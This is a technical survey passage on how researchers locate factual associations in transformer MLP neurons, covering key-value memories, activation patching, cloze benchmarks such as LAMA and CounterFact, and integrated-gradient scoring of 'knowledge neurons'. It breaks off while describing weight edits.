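# Locating Factual Knowledge in the MLP Neurons of Transformers

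## What it would mean for a fact to be stored in a neuron

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. Given the text "The Space Needle is in the city of", models in OpenAI's GPT family continue with "Seattle", a word that isn't in the prompt. A model's output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, so the link between the tower and the city has to come from the weights.

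It is an open question whether a transformer stores a fact in a small part of the network that researchers can identify, or across a great many weights that also do other work. Since about 2020, much of the search has focused on MLP layers and the individual neurons inside them. These studies mostly use simple facts that fit a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle).

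In such a prompt, the model's prediction depends heavily on the subject's name. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a run in which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001, even though the rest of the sentence still indicates that the answer is a city.

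### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in the run above, "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le". It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state, written $h_i^{(l)}$ for token $i$ and layer $l$. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, each layer keeps the old hidden state and adds two terms to it:

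$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the attention layer, which gathers information from the hidden states of other tokens. Information has no other way to move between positions. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP layer (many papers call it the feed-forward layer), which works on one position at a time and applies the same weights at every position:

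$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x), \qquad x = \gamma(h + a)$$

The formula omits indices. Here $h$ is the token's hidden state from the previous layer, and $a$ is the current layer's attention output. The function $\gamma$ rescales their sum to give $x$, which the matrix $W_{fc}$ maps to a longer vector. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ suppresses that vector's negative entries, and $W_{proj}$ maps the result back to the size of a hidden state. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the hidden state of the final token, "of". The information that determines "Seattle" must therefore reach a position five tokens after the end of the subject's name.

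Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final hidden state at a position equals the starting vector plus the sum of all attention and MLP outputs at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that this additive structure makes transformers easy to take apart. However, each layer computes its output from the sum so far, so the content of a late layer's output may come entirely from an earlier one.

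Research on this topic often uses two families of transformer, BERT and GPT. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. A GPT model predicts the next token using only the tokens before it. In the Space Needle prompt, GPT's hidden states at "le" are therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "is in the city of" or "opened in the year". If a GPT model looks up anything about the Space Needle at that token, it does so before processing the relation, whereas BERT's hidden states at the same token can already reflect the relation.

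### The neuron as a key and a value

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's layer weights: $8d^2$ numbers per layer for hidden states of length $d$, against $4d^2$ for attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an account of what all those weights do. It begins with a rearrangement of the formula above. Keep $x$ for the rescaled input, and write $k_j$ for row $j$ of $W_{fc}$ and $v_j$ for column $j$ of $W_{proj}$. Then, leaving out constant terms,

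$$m = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Its input weights $k_j$ work as a key because the dot product $k_j \cdot x$ is large when the input $x$ points in the direction of $k_j$. Its output weights $v_j$ work as a value, a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state in proportion to how strongly the key matched. An earlier design, the neural memory, has almost the same form, except that it passes the match scores through a softmax, which makes them sum to one.

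The algebra so far holds for any weights, including random ones. The empirical claim is that in a trained model the keys respond to recognisable patterns in text and the values favour words that tend to follow those patterns. Geva and colleagues tested this claim on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. The model has 4,096 neurons per layer, 65,536 in all.

To study the keys, they drew ten neurons at random from each layer. They ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in its training text and kept the 25 prefixes that most activated each of the 160 neurons. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending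 in the word "substitutes". One in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", one in layer 13 to text that ended partway through a range of times, and one in layer 16 to writing about television shows. Patterns of wording dominated layers 1 to 9, and patterns of topic or meaning were more prominent from layer 10 up. A second test on 1,600 neurons was consistent with this, since deleting the last word of a triggering text changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

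For the values, they multiplied each $v_j$ by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into word scores, which gives a ranking of the vocabulary for each neuron. They then checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed the text that triggered the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Random choice is a weak baseline, since a neuron that always favoured a common word would beat it too. Among the 100 values that put the most probability on a single word, 46 had a top-ranked word that followed at least one of their neuron's top 50 triggers.

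This is good evidence that many neurons detect patterns, but much weaker evidence that they store facts. None of the patterns that Geva and colleagues print resembles (Space Needle, located in, Seattle), though a sample of 160 out of 65,536 neurons could easily miss any that specialise in single landmarks. The experiments also did not test how switching a neuron off changed the output. Neurons also seldom act alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top-ranked word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of".

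Keys in the middle layers are also hard to interpret, which *MemoryLLM* (2026) gives as the motive for a different architecture. A key in layer 10 is matched against a hidden state into which nine layers have already mixed context, rather than against the input text. A description such as "television shows" is therefore a human guess, based on examples, about what a region of vector space represents.

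The key-value form carries over to newer models with one change. Models such as Llama 3 use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has a second set of input weights $g_j$ and its activation is the product $(g_j \cdot x)\,\mathrm{Swish}(k_j \cdot x)$, where Swish is a smooth relative of $\sigma$. The neuron still adds a fixed vector $v_j$, but its activation can now be strongly negative, in which case it subtracts the vector. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the interpretability of neurons in five models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with that of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into cleaner parts, and found similar scores. On one test, which predicts properties of a text such as its sentiment from a few activations, the neurons of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B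 scored 0.827 and the autoencoder 0.846. A model with random weights scored 0.798, so this test is weak evidence that either is interpretable.

Researchers also disagree about whether a single neuron is the right unit. Meng and colleagues, for example, treat $W_{proj}$ as a linear associative memory, in which a key is a pattern of activation across the whole layer.

### Four claims about one component

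Suppose an experiment picks out a neuron, or a whole MLP layer, as important for "Seattle". Four different statements could be true of it.

1. The component carries information about the fact during a run. Anyone who could read its activation could tell that the answer is Seattle.
2. The answer depends on the component. Damage its activation and "Seattle" goes away.
3. The component is enough to restore the answer. Copy its activation from an intact run into a run with a damaged subject, and "Seattle" comes back.
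4. The weights there hold the fact. The fixed numbers in the component connect this subject to this object, whether or not any prompt is running.

Saying that a neuron carries a fact, that the model's answer depends on the neuron, or that restoring the neuron's activation recovers the answer is a claim about activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt, whereas saying that a neuron holds the fact is a claim about weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Hase and colleagues similarly write that tracing activations shows where a forward pass carries factual information, and that where best to change the model is a separate question.

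The usual evidence for the first claim is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a probe can succeed on information the model never uses. The claims about dependence and restoration need interventions, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) match each to an experiment in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To test dependence, a researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and sees whether the answer breaks. To test restoration, the researcher puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and sees whether the answer returns. Even if it does, this does not show that the component is sufficient as Barez and colleagues define the word, which requires the behaviour to occur when only that component is active. The rest of the network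 is still running in the experiment, and the restored component relies on everything downstream of it.

Published papers often word their claims too loosely to keep these distinctions clear. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They blame unsettled terminology more than bad experiments. One of their examples is the verb "encodes", and "stores" can cause the same problem.

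A toy network with two neurons shows how the first three claims can hold without the fourth. Neuron A is in an early layer and neuron B is in a later one, and both act at the token "le". The example ignores how the answer then travels to the end of the prompt. A's input weights match a direction $s$, which is present in the hidden state when the subject is the Space Needle. Its output weights write a direction $c$, which represents being in Seattle. B's input weights match $c$, and its output weights raise the probability of the word "Seattle". In an intact run, $s$ activates A, A writes $c$, and $c$ activates B. When noise is added to the subject, $s$ is missing and both neurons stay at zero.

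| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Its activation reveals the answer | yes | yes |
| Silencing it removes "Seattle" | yes | yes |
| Restoring it in the noised run brings "Seattle" back | yes | yes |
| Its weights link the Space Needle to Seattle | yes | no |

Only A's weights are specific to the tower. B's weights connect an internal code to a word, and they would do the same for Pike Place Market. The model needs both neurons to produce the word "Seattle", but B's step is the same for every fact about Seattle, so if B stored this fact, it would store all of them. Reading, silencing and restoring the neurons on this one prompt cannot distinguish A from B, but adding a prompt about Pike Place Market can, because it activates B and leaves A at zero.

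B passes the restoration test because it is computed after A. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a clean activation from a late layer already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Copying B's activation into the noised run therefore carries over A's effect, although A stays inactive in that run. In the extreme case, restoring the final token's hidden state after the last layer always recovers the answer in full, even though that state contains no weights.

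Weights can also hold a fact and still fail a test. If A has a duplicate with the same weights, and either one writes enough of $c$ to activate B, silencing A changes nothing because the duplicate still activates B. If instead each writes half of $c$ and B needs all of it, silencing A removes the answer, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two arrangements as an OR gate and an AND gate. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version for a simplified model. It shows that the effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its activations in the two runs, that the effect of removing it depends on its activation in the receiving run, and that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

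Real transformers contain something like the twin. When researchers disable certain attention heads, others that had been doing little take over part of their work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the drop in the output reflected less than a third of what the disabled component normally supplied.

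## How cloze tests measure whether a model knows a fact

Before researchers look for a fact in a model's weights, they need evidence that the model learned it. They usually test this with a cloze prompt, a sentence that states the fact but leaves the object blank. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it fills the blank correctly, and much later work has adopted this definition. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) use the same test in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to search for the neurons behind BERT's answers.

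This definition depends only on the output, so a correct answer counts as knowledge whether the model recalled the fact, used the sound of a name, or gave the most common answer to that kind of question. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants correct answers, but it matters to someone searching the weights for the fact, which may not be stored there if the model didn't recall it.

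### From a triple to a score

The test starts with a template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". Putting in the subject and blanking the object turns the triple (Dante, born in, Florence) into "Dante was born in ___". BERT receives a mask symbol in the blank. A GPT model receives the text up to the blank, so its templates have to end with the object. Either way the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

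$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Petroni and colleagues built the LAMA (Language Model Analysis) probe on this procedure. Most of its facts, 34,039 across 41 relations, come from T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text. Google-RE adds 5,527 facts about people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death. ConceptNet adds 11,458 commonsense facts, such as "Ravens can fly", and the question-answering dataset SQuAD adds 305 questions reworded as statements.

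LAMA includes only facts whose object is a single token, because results for longer answers would have depended on the method used to search for and score them. The models' vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 to 800,000 tokens, so each model ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all of them shared.

The main metric, precision at one (P@1), is the share of prompts for which the correct object ranks first. LAMA computes it for each relation and then averages over relations, so each relation counts equally regardless of how many facts it has. When a subject has several correct objects, LAMA removes all but the one being tested from the ranking.

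A model gets credit only if it ranks the dataset's exact answer first. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, but it scored zero because Rome was marginally ahead of the correct answer, Florence. It also scored zero for placing the politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party, because the dataset spells it "Labor".

BERT-large had the best overall results of the six models, with 32.3% on T-REx, 10.5% on Google-RE, 19.2% on ConceptNet and 17.4% on SQuAD. A baseline that ignores the subject and ranks objects by how often they occur with each relation in the test data scored 22.0% on T-REx. On one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large scored 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%, so BERT-large's score there is little evidence that it used the subject.

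Petroni and colleagues argue that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better template might have drawn out an answer that theirs missed. This is a fair point about wrong answers, but it doesn't account for right answers that the model reached without knowing the fact. They acknowledge that BERT may have learned only which words occur together.

### Right answers from names

Some LAMA prompts contain their own answer, as with "London Jazz Festival is located in". Others contain a strong hint, such as a name that suggests which language a person speaks. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of two French actors, Jean Marais and Daniel Ceccaldi. Someone who says that Marais spoke French seems to know about him, but if they also say that Ceccaldi spoke Italian, they are probably guessing from how the names sound. BERT made the same kind of mistake.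 Guessing from names earns a high score on LAMA because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian.

LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names", is a subset of LAMA made to measure how much the subject's name helps a model guess the answer. One filter removes facts whose answer appears in the subject's name. A second has BERT complete a prompt such as "Jean is a common name in the following language" for the subject's first name and surname, and removes the fact if either name gives away the answer.

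*A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) collects scores on both versions. The filter lowered the score of CoLAKE, a model trained with extra factual data, from 28.8% to 20.4% on T-REx and by about half, from 9.5% to 4.9%, on Google-RE, which is mostly about people. Not every lost point was a guess, because a model may know where someone comes from even when the name suggests the answer.

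### Negation and misleading words

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) kept LAMA's facts but inserted "not" into its templates. A correct answer to the original prompt should then be wrong for the negated one. Yet for T-REx relations in which many subjects share an object, BERT-large gave the same top answer to both versions 45.0% of the time, and one version of ELMo, an older type of network, did so 89.4% of the time. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and about 74% after "Birds cannot".

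The test doesn't let a model decline to answer, so the model must fill the blank even when no answer is sensible. Kassner and Schütze also found that lack of examples was only part of the problem. They trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and it reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of those it had to infer. After further training on labelled true and false sentences, it classified new ones perfectly.

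Their other probe puts a misleading word, a "misprime", in front of a prompt that BERT-large had answered correctly. When the prompt was about where the writer Anatoly Alexine was born, BERT-large gave Moscow a probability of about 30%. With "Kiev?" in front of the same sentence, it gave Kiev a probability of nearly 100%. The table shows how many percentage points BERT-large's accuracy fell from 100%.

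| Word placed before "Munich is located in" | T-REx, many subjects per object | Google-RE, place of birth |
|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| The answer to another prompt for the relation ("Somalia?") | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| A wrong answer that BERT itself ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 41.2 | 98.4 |

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT's answers resemble shallow pattern matching more than recall. The misprimes support this less strongly than the size of the drops suggests. BERT had answered all of these prompts correctly before the extra word was added, so something in its weights favoured the right object, and a nearby word can outweigh a stored association without erasing it. The near-total loss on birthplaces does fit the evidence about names, since a guess from a name should be easy to displace. The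 negation results are stronger evidence, because they suggest that BERT often links subject and object while ignoring part of the sentence's meaning.

### What other wordings can fix

Templates can also make a cloze test underestimate a model's knowledge. One LAMA template reads "[S] is affiliated with the [O] religion", which calls for an adjective such as "Islamic", but the dataset's answer is the noun "Islam". In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) put completed examples of the same relation before each prompt. For the religion template, one example raised BERT-large's accuracy by 51 points and five raised it by 70. Across T-REx, ten examples with similar subjects raised accuracy from 32.5% to 44.8%, slightly above the 43.9% that an earlier method reached by combining up to 40 paraphrases.

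Part of that gain may not reflect knowledge. In one of their illustrations, BERT-large predicted that Rodmarton, an English village, was a "farmer", with 3.9% probability. After the example "Nantmor is a village", it predicted "village" with 75.5%, but the example contains that word. An unrelated example about an airport produced "town" at 16.9% and "village" at 14.7%, which is better evidence that BERT had learned something about Rodmarton. On Google-RE, the ten examples lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%, and Adolphs and colleagues suspect that the original answers were partly guesses from names.

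Prompts tuned automatically for accuracy raise a similar doubt, because the tuning can pick up which answers are common in the test. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, review this work and find broad disagreement over what kind of knowledge pretrained models acquire. Some studies suggest that ordinary pretraining may be enough to give a model knowledge like that in a database of facts, while others conclude that what it learns is not precise or robust enough. Safavi and Koutra observe that each study sets its own standard for what a model should know, which leads to different conclusions.

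ParaRel, a dataset from 2021, addresses the wording problem by supplying many expert-written templates for each of 38 T-REx relations. It was built to test whether a model gives the same answer to paraphrases, and BERT-type models typically did not. The paraphrases can also help locate facts, because a component that responds to the fact should still respond when the wording changes, unlike one that responds to a particular phrase. Dai and colleagues kept the 34 relations with at least four templates. These have 8.63 templates on average and yield 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. A later section examines whether the neurons they find are consistent across wordings.

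### Neighbouring subjects and obscure ones

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues derived from ParaRel, tests changes to a model's facts. Earlier benchmarks often used new facts to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it was. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records therefore pairs a true triple with a false object that generally starts out less probable than the true one. Two paraphrases test whether a change carries over to other wordings, and up to ten further prompts test whether facts about neighbouring subjects stay the same. If a record changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to another city, the neighbours might be the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which the model should still place in Paris. Like Pike Place Market in the toy network above, the neighbours help distinguish a component specific to one subject from one that serves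 every subject with the same object.

PopQA adds a measure of how obscure a fact is by recording the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built it for *When Not to Trust Language Models* because existing question sets were mostly about famous subjects. It has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations. It uses ordinary questions instead of blanks, and an output counts as correct if it contains a correct answer.

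GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, it scored 19%, compared with 15% for a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters, so greater size helped mainly with popular facts. For questions about a subject's country, however, accuracy was high and did not vary with popularity. Mallen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were using surface clues.

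### Keeping only the facts a model gets right

Experiments that locate facts mostly measure how an intervention changes the probability of the right answer. If the model never favoured that answer, the intervention has nothing to remove or restore. In 22% of the CounterFact records that Meng and colleagues tested, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one. Researchers therefore filter for "known" facts first.

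For their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue the CounterFact templates, choosing the most likely token at each step. They kept a text if the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word, and used everything before the object as the prompt. They drew 1,000 of these texts. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0%, so a fact could count as "known" without the model being confident.

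This filter favours well-known subjects and leaves out facts that the model has learned but does not produce for that template. It also keeps correct answers that were lucky or easy to guess. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts counted as known to GPT-2 XL, a set that later studies often reuse. They flagged an answer for name bias much as LAMA-UHN does, and for prompt bias if the model also favoured it when "He" or "It" replaced the subject.

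By these tests, 510 of the 1,209 answers may rest on a shortcut. About 365 answers, some of them also among the 510, concern subjects that the paper considers too obscure for the model to have memorised. Excluding both groups leaves roughly 478 answers, or 40%, that the model plausibly recalled. The true number could be higher or lower, because the model may not have used an available shortcut, and with only one prompt per fact, an answer that passes both tests may still be correct by chance.

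Letting the model write part of the prompt created new problems. Some prompts give the answer away, such as one that ends "plays the sport of ice", where the answer is "hockey". Eight prompts contain the word "not", so the "correct" answer makes the sentence false. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject's name made the answer more probable, which is hard to explain if the model was using the name to recall the fact.

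Saynova and colleagues propose a stricter filter. To count as recall, an answer must be correct, concern a sufficiently popular subject, raise neither flag, and rank in the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. The filter kept 191 facts in seven relations for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B. Causal tracing gives different patterns for these facts than for shortcuts and guesses, so the filter affects what localization studies find.

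Requiring the same answer across several paraphrases helps rule out chance, but not a shortcut that works under every wording. Saynova and colleagues also tested invented people, about whom a model can't have learned anything. GPT-2 XL predicted that the invented "Serok Nuvrome" was a citizen of Ukraine in six different wordings. Tests of agreement across paraphrases therefore need a separate check for shortcuts based on names and popularity.

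### What has replaced LAMA

LAMA's single-token rule and its reliance on a mask limited it to certain answers and certain models. BEAR, a probe from 2024 that *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes as a way around both limits, writes out a full statement for each candidate answer and ranks the statements. In the example that *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) gives, the model compares "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" with "Balach Marri died in Iran". For a GPT model the score of a statement $x$ is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities:

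$$\log P(x) = \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The tokens before the object are the same in every version, so they cancel out of the comparison, and the object can be any length. The result depends on how plausible the wrong candidates are, so *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses both hard and random candidates to separate precise knowledge from shallow cues.

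Other recent work allows a question to have several answers or none. In the LM-KBC challenges, which *REAP* (2026) uses as its setting, a model must list every correct object, and the correct list may be empty. *LLMpedia* (2026) argues that all such tests cover only what the experimenter thought to ask. It instead has models write encyclopedia articles and then checks the claims in them. An earlier project of this kind extracted 101 million triples from a model.

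Localization studies have mostly kept using cloze prompts because computing a gradient or measuring the effect of restoring an activation requires a single number, and the probability of the next token is the simplest choice. Newer models often split names into several tokens, so this probability may cover only part of the answer. In the data of Saynova and colleagues, Llama 2 is counted as correct about where the emperor Nikephoros III died when it produces "Constantin", the first part of "Constantinople".

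## Scoring single neurons by their effect on the answer

After collecting facts that a model answers correctly, with several wordings for each, a researcher measures how much each neuron contributes to the answer. Dai and colleagues did this for BERT-base, a smaller BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They scored every neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct object, kept those that scored highly under most wordings of the same fact, and called them knowledge neurons.

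The search scored activations only at the masked token, where BERT fills in the answer. It therefore leaves out any neuron that acts at the subject's name, as both neurons in the toy network above did.

### The integral behind the score

Let $P(w)$ be the probability that BERT gives the correct object when an experimenter sets one neuron's activation at the mask to $w$, and let $\bar w$ be that neuron's activation in an ordinary run. An obvious way to score the neuron is to multiply $\bar w$ by the gradient of $P$ at $\bar w$, which measures how strongly the probability responds to a small change in the activation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed how this can go wrong, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although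 the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. Dai and colleagues used zero as the baseline, which gives the score

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

In practice they replaced the integral with an average over 20 evenly spaced points:

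$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) \approx \frac{\bar w}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

Twenty steps is at the low end of what Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

As a toy example, suppose $P(w) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(2w - 1)$ and the neuron's ordinary activation is 1. The probability is 0.269 at $w = 0$ and 0.731 at $w = 1$, so the integral is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. The 20-step sum also gives 0.462. The gradient at $w = 1$ alone would give 0.393, because the curve is flattening there.

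When only one neuron varies, as here, the score equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero, so a researcher could get the same number without gradients by running the model twice.

### Scaling one neuron or a whole layer

The formula that Dai and colleagues print varies one neuron and leaves the others alone, but their implementation almost certainly does something like scaling all 3,072 activations of a layer together. They report that finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average on V100 graphics processors. Scaling each neuron separately would take 9 × 20 × 36,864 gradient computations, or about 6.6 million, which is roughly 500,000 per second and far too fast for this hardware. If a layer's activations are scaled together, one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron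 in the layer, and the total falls to 9 × 20 × 12 = 2,160 computations, or about 160 per second.

The score then becomes

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_1, \ldots, \alpha \bar w_n)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

and it no longer equals the effect of zeroing neuron $i$. What still holds is a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness: the scores of all the neurons in the layer add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer at that position. Each score is a share of that total, and the share can differ a good deal from what the neuron does alone. The table compares the two for pairs of neurons. The last row is an example from Sundararajan and colleagues.

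| Output as a function of two activations | Ordinary activations | Scores when both scale together | Effect of zeroing each one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, w_1 + w_2)$: either is enough | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| $w_1 w_2$: both are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| $\min(w_1, w_2)$: the smaller one sets the output | 1 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Scaling the whole layer together gives credit to two neurons that back each other up (first row), whereas zeroing them one by one would miss both. But it can give no credit to a neuron that is necessary for the output (last row). So a high score is a reason to test a neuron by intervention, but it doesn't replace the test.

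### How the method picks its neurons

Each prompt now has 36,864 scores, which Dai and colleagues reduce in two steps. First they keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score for that prompt. The cut-off is 0.02 if the highest score is 0.10, but only 0.0002 if it is 0.001. Practically every prompt is therefore left with some neurons, even one for which no single neuron matters much.

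The second step compares wordings to drop neurons that respond to syntax or to a particular phrase. Dai and colleagues start by keeping neurons that pass the first step for more than 70% of a fact's prompts, or at least seven of nine wordings. For each relation, they then adjust this threshold five percentage points at a time until the average number of neurons per fact is between 2 and 5.

The method reports only a handful of neurons per fact because its stopping rule is tuned to produce that many, so the count is not evidence that BERT concentrates a fact in so few places. A target of 20 to 50 would probably have produced longer lists from the same scores. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) studied how activations relate to outputs across neurons in general, instead of searching for a short list, and its measurements suggest that a broad range of neurons can shift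 a factual answer.

### What zeroing and doubling did in BERT

For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same two steps with a cruder score, the neuron's activation. The stopping rule ensured that this selected nearly the same number of neurons per fact, but they behaved very differently from those selected by the original score.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation only |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
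| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a drop of 29% would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. That is a large effect for four neurons out of 36,864, but on average about 70% of the probability remains. Dai and colleagues suggest that the neurons for some relations may be spread more widely, so an experimenter would have to change more of them.

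Strongly active neurons are a fairly weak baseline. About half of them are shared by facts with different relations, so many probably have general functions that have little to do with any fact. The doubling result is more informative than the zeroing result because the score covers only activations between zero and the ordinary value, and doubling goes outside that range.

An open-source reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, repeated both experiments on an uncased version of BERT-base and got similar results, though with slightly larger effects on supposedly unrelated facts. Its developer suspects that some of these comparison prompts weren't unrelated, since the code picked them by an identifier that could differ between two prompts expressing the same fact.

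Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 selected neurons on average, or about 30% of those selected for each fact, while facts with different relations share almost none. Some of the selected neurons therefore seem to be tied more to the relation, or to the type of answer it calls for, than to any particular fact.

Most of the selected neurons are in the topmost layers. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), for example, the method picks one neuron in layer 9 and one in layer 10. This is partly to be expected, because the method scores only the masked position, where the upper layers are the last to add to the hidden state that BERT turns into an answer. In GPT models, causal tracing points to the middle layers instead, as a later section describes.

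### Do the neurons respond to the fact in ordinary text?

Dai and colleagues had chosen the neurons using ParaRel's templates, which are short and artificial, so they collected new text with the Bing search engine. For each fact, they gathered up to ten passages that mention both the subject and the object, 210,217 across all facts, and masked the object. As a control, they gathered 266,020 passages selected only for mentioning the subject, and masked random words. A third group consisted of randomly sampled prompts.

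The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages with both subject and object, 0.019 on passages chosen for the subject alone, and −0.018 on random prompts. The neurons chosen by activation averaged 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244, which hardly differed across the three groups. The knowledge neurons' near-zero averages also support using zero as the baseline for the integral, because they suggest that a knowledge neuron's activation is close to zero on unrelated text.

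However, the groups also differ in the missing word, which is always the object, such as "Dublin", in the first group but can be anything in the control group. A neuron that becomes active whenever BERT predicts "Dublin", whatever the subject, would produce the same averages. To rule this out, the control group would need passages in which the missing word is "Dublin" but the fact is a different one.

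The individual examples are a little more informative because the masked word is the same in all of them. The neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". For Kuwait's continent, the highest value was 6.63, on a sentence calling it one of the smallest countries in Asia, and the lowest was −0.59, on text about a company named Noor Asia with businesses in Kuwait. So the neurons respond to more than the two names occurring together. Their activation could still reflect BERT's confidence in the answer, which is presumably lower for the sentence about an iconic destination.

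### Changing the neurons' output weights

Zeroing an activation affects one run of the model. Dai and colleagues also changed the weights, first to update facts and then to erase relations.

For the updates, they took ten facts per relation that BERT had learned and chose a false object of the same type for each, such as another city. They kept only knowledge neurons that fewer than 10% of the relation's facts shared, and changed each one's output weights $v$ to

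$$v' = v - \mathbf{t} + 8\,\mathbf{t'}$$

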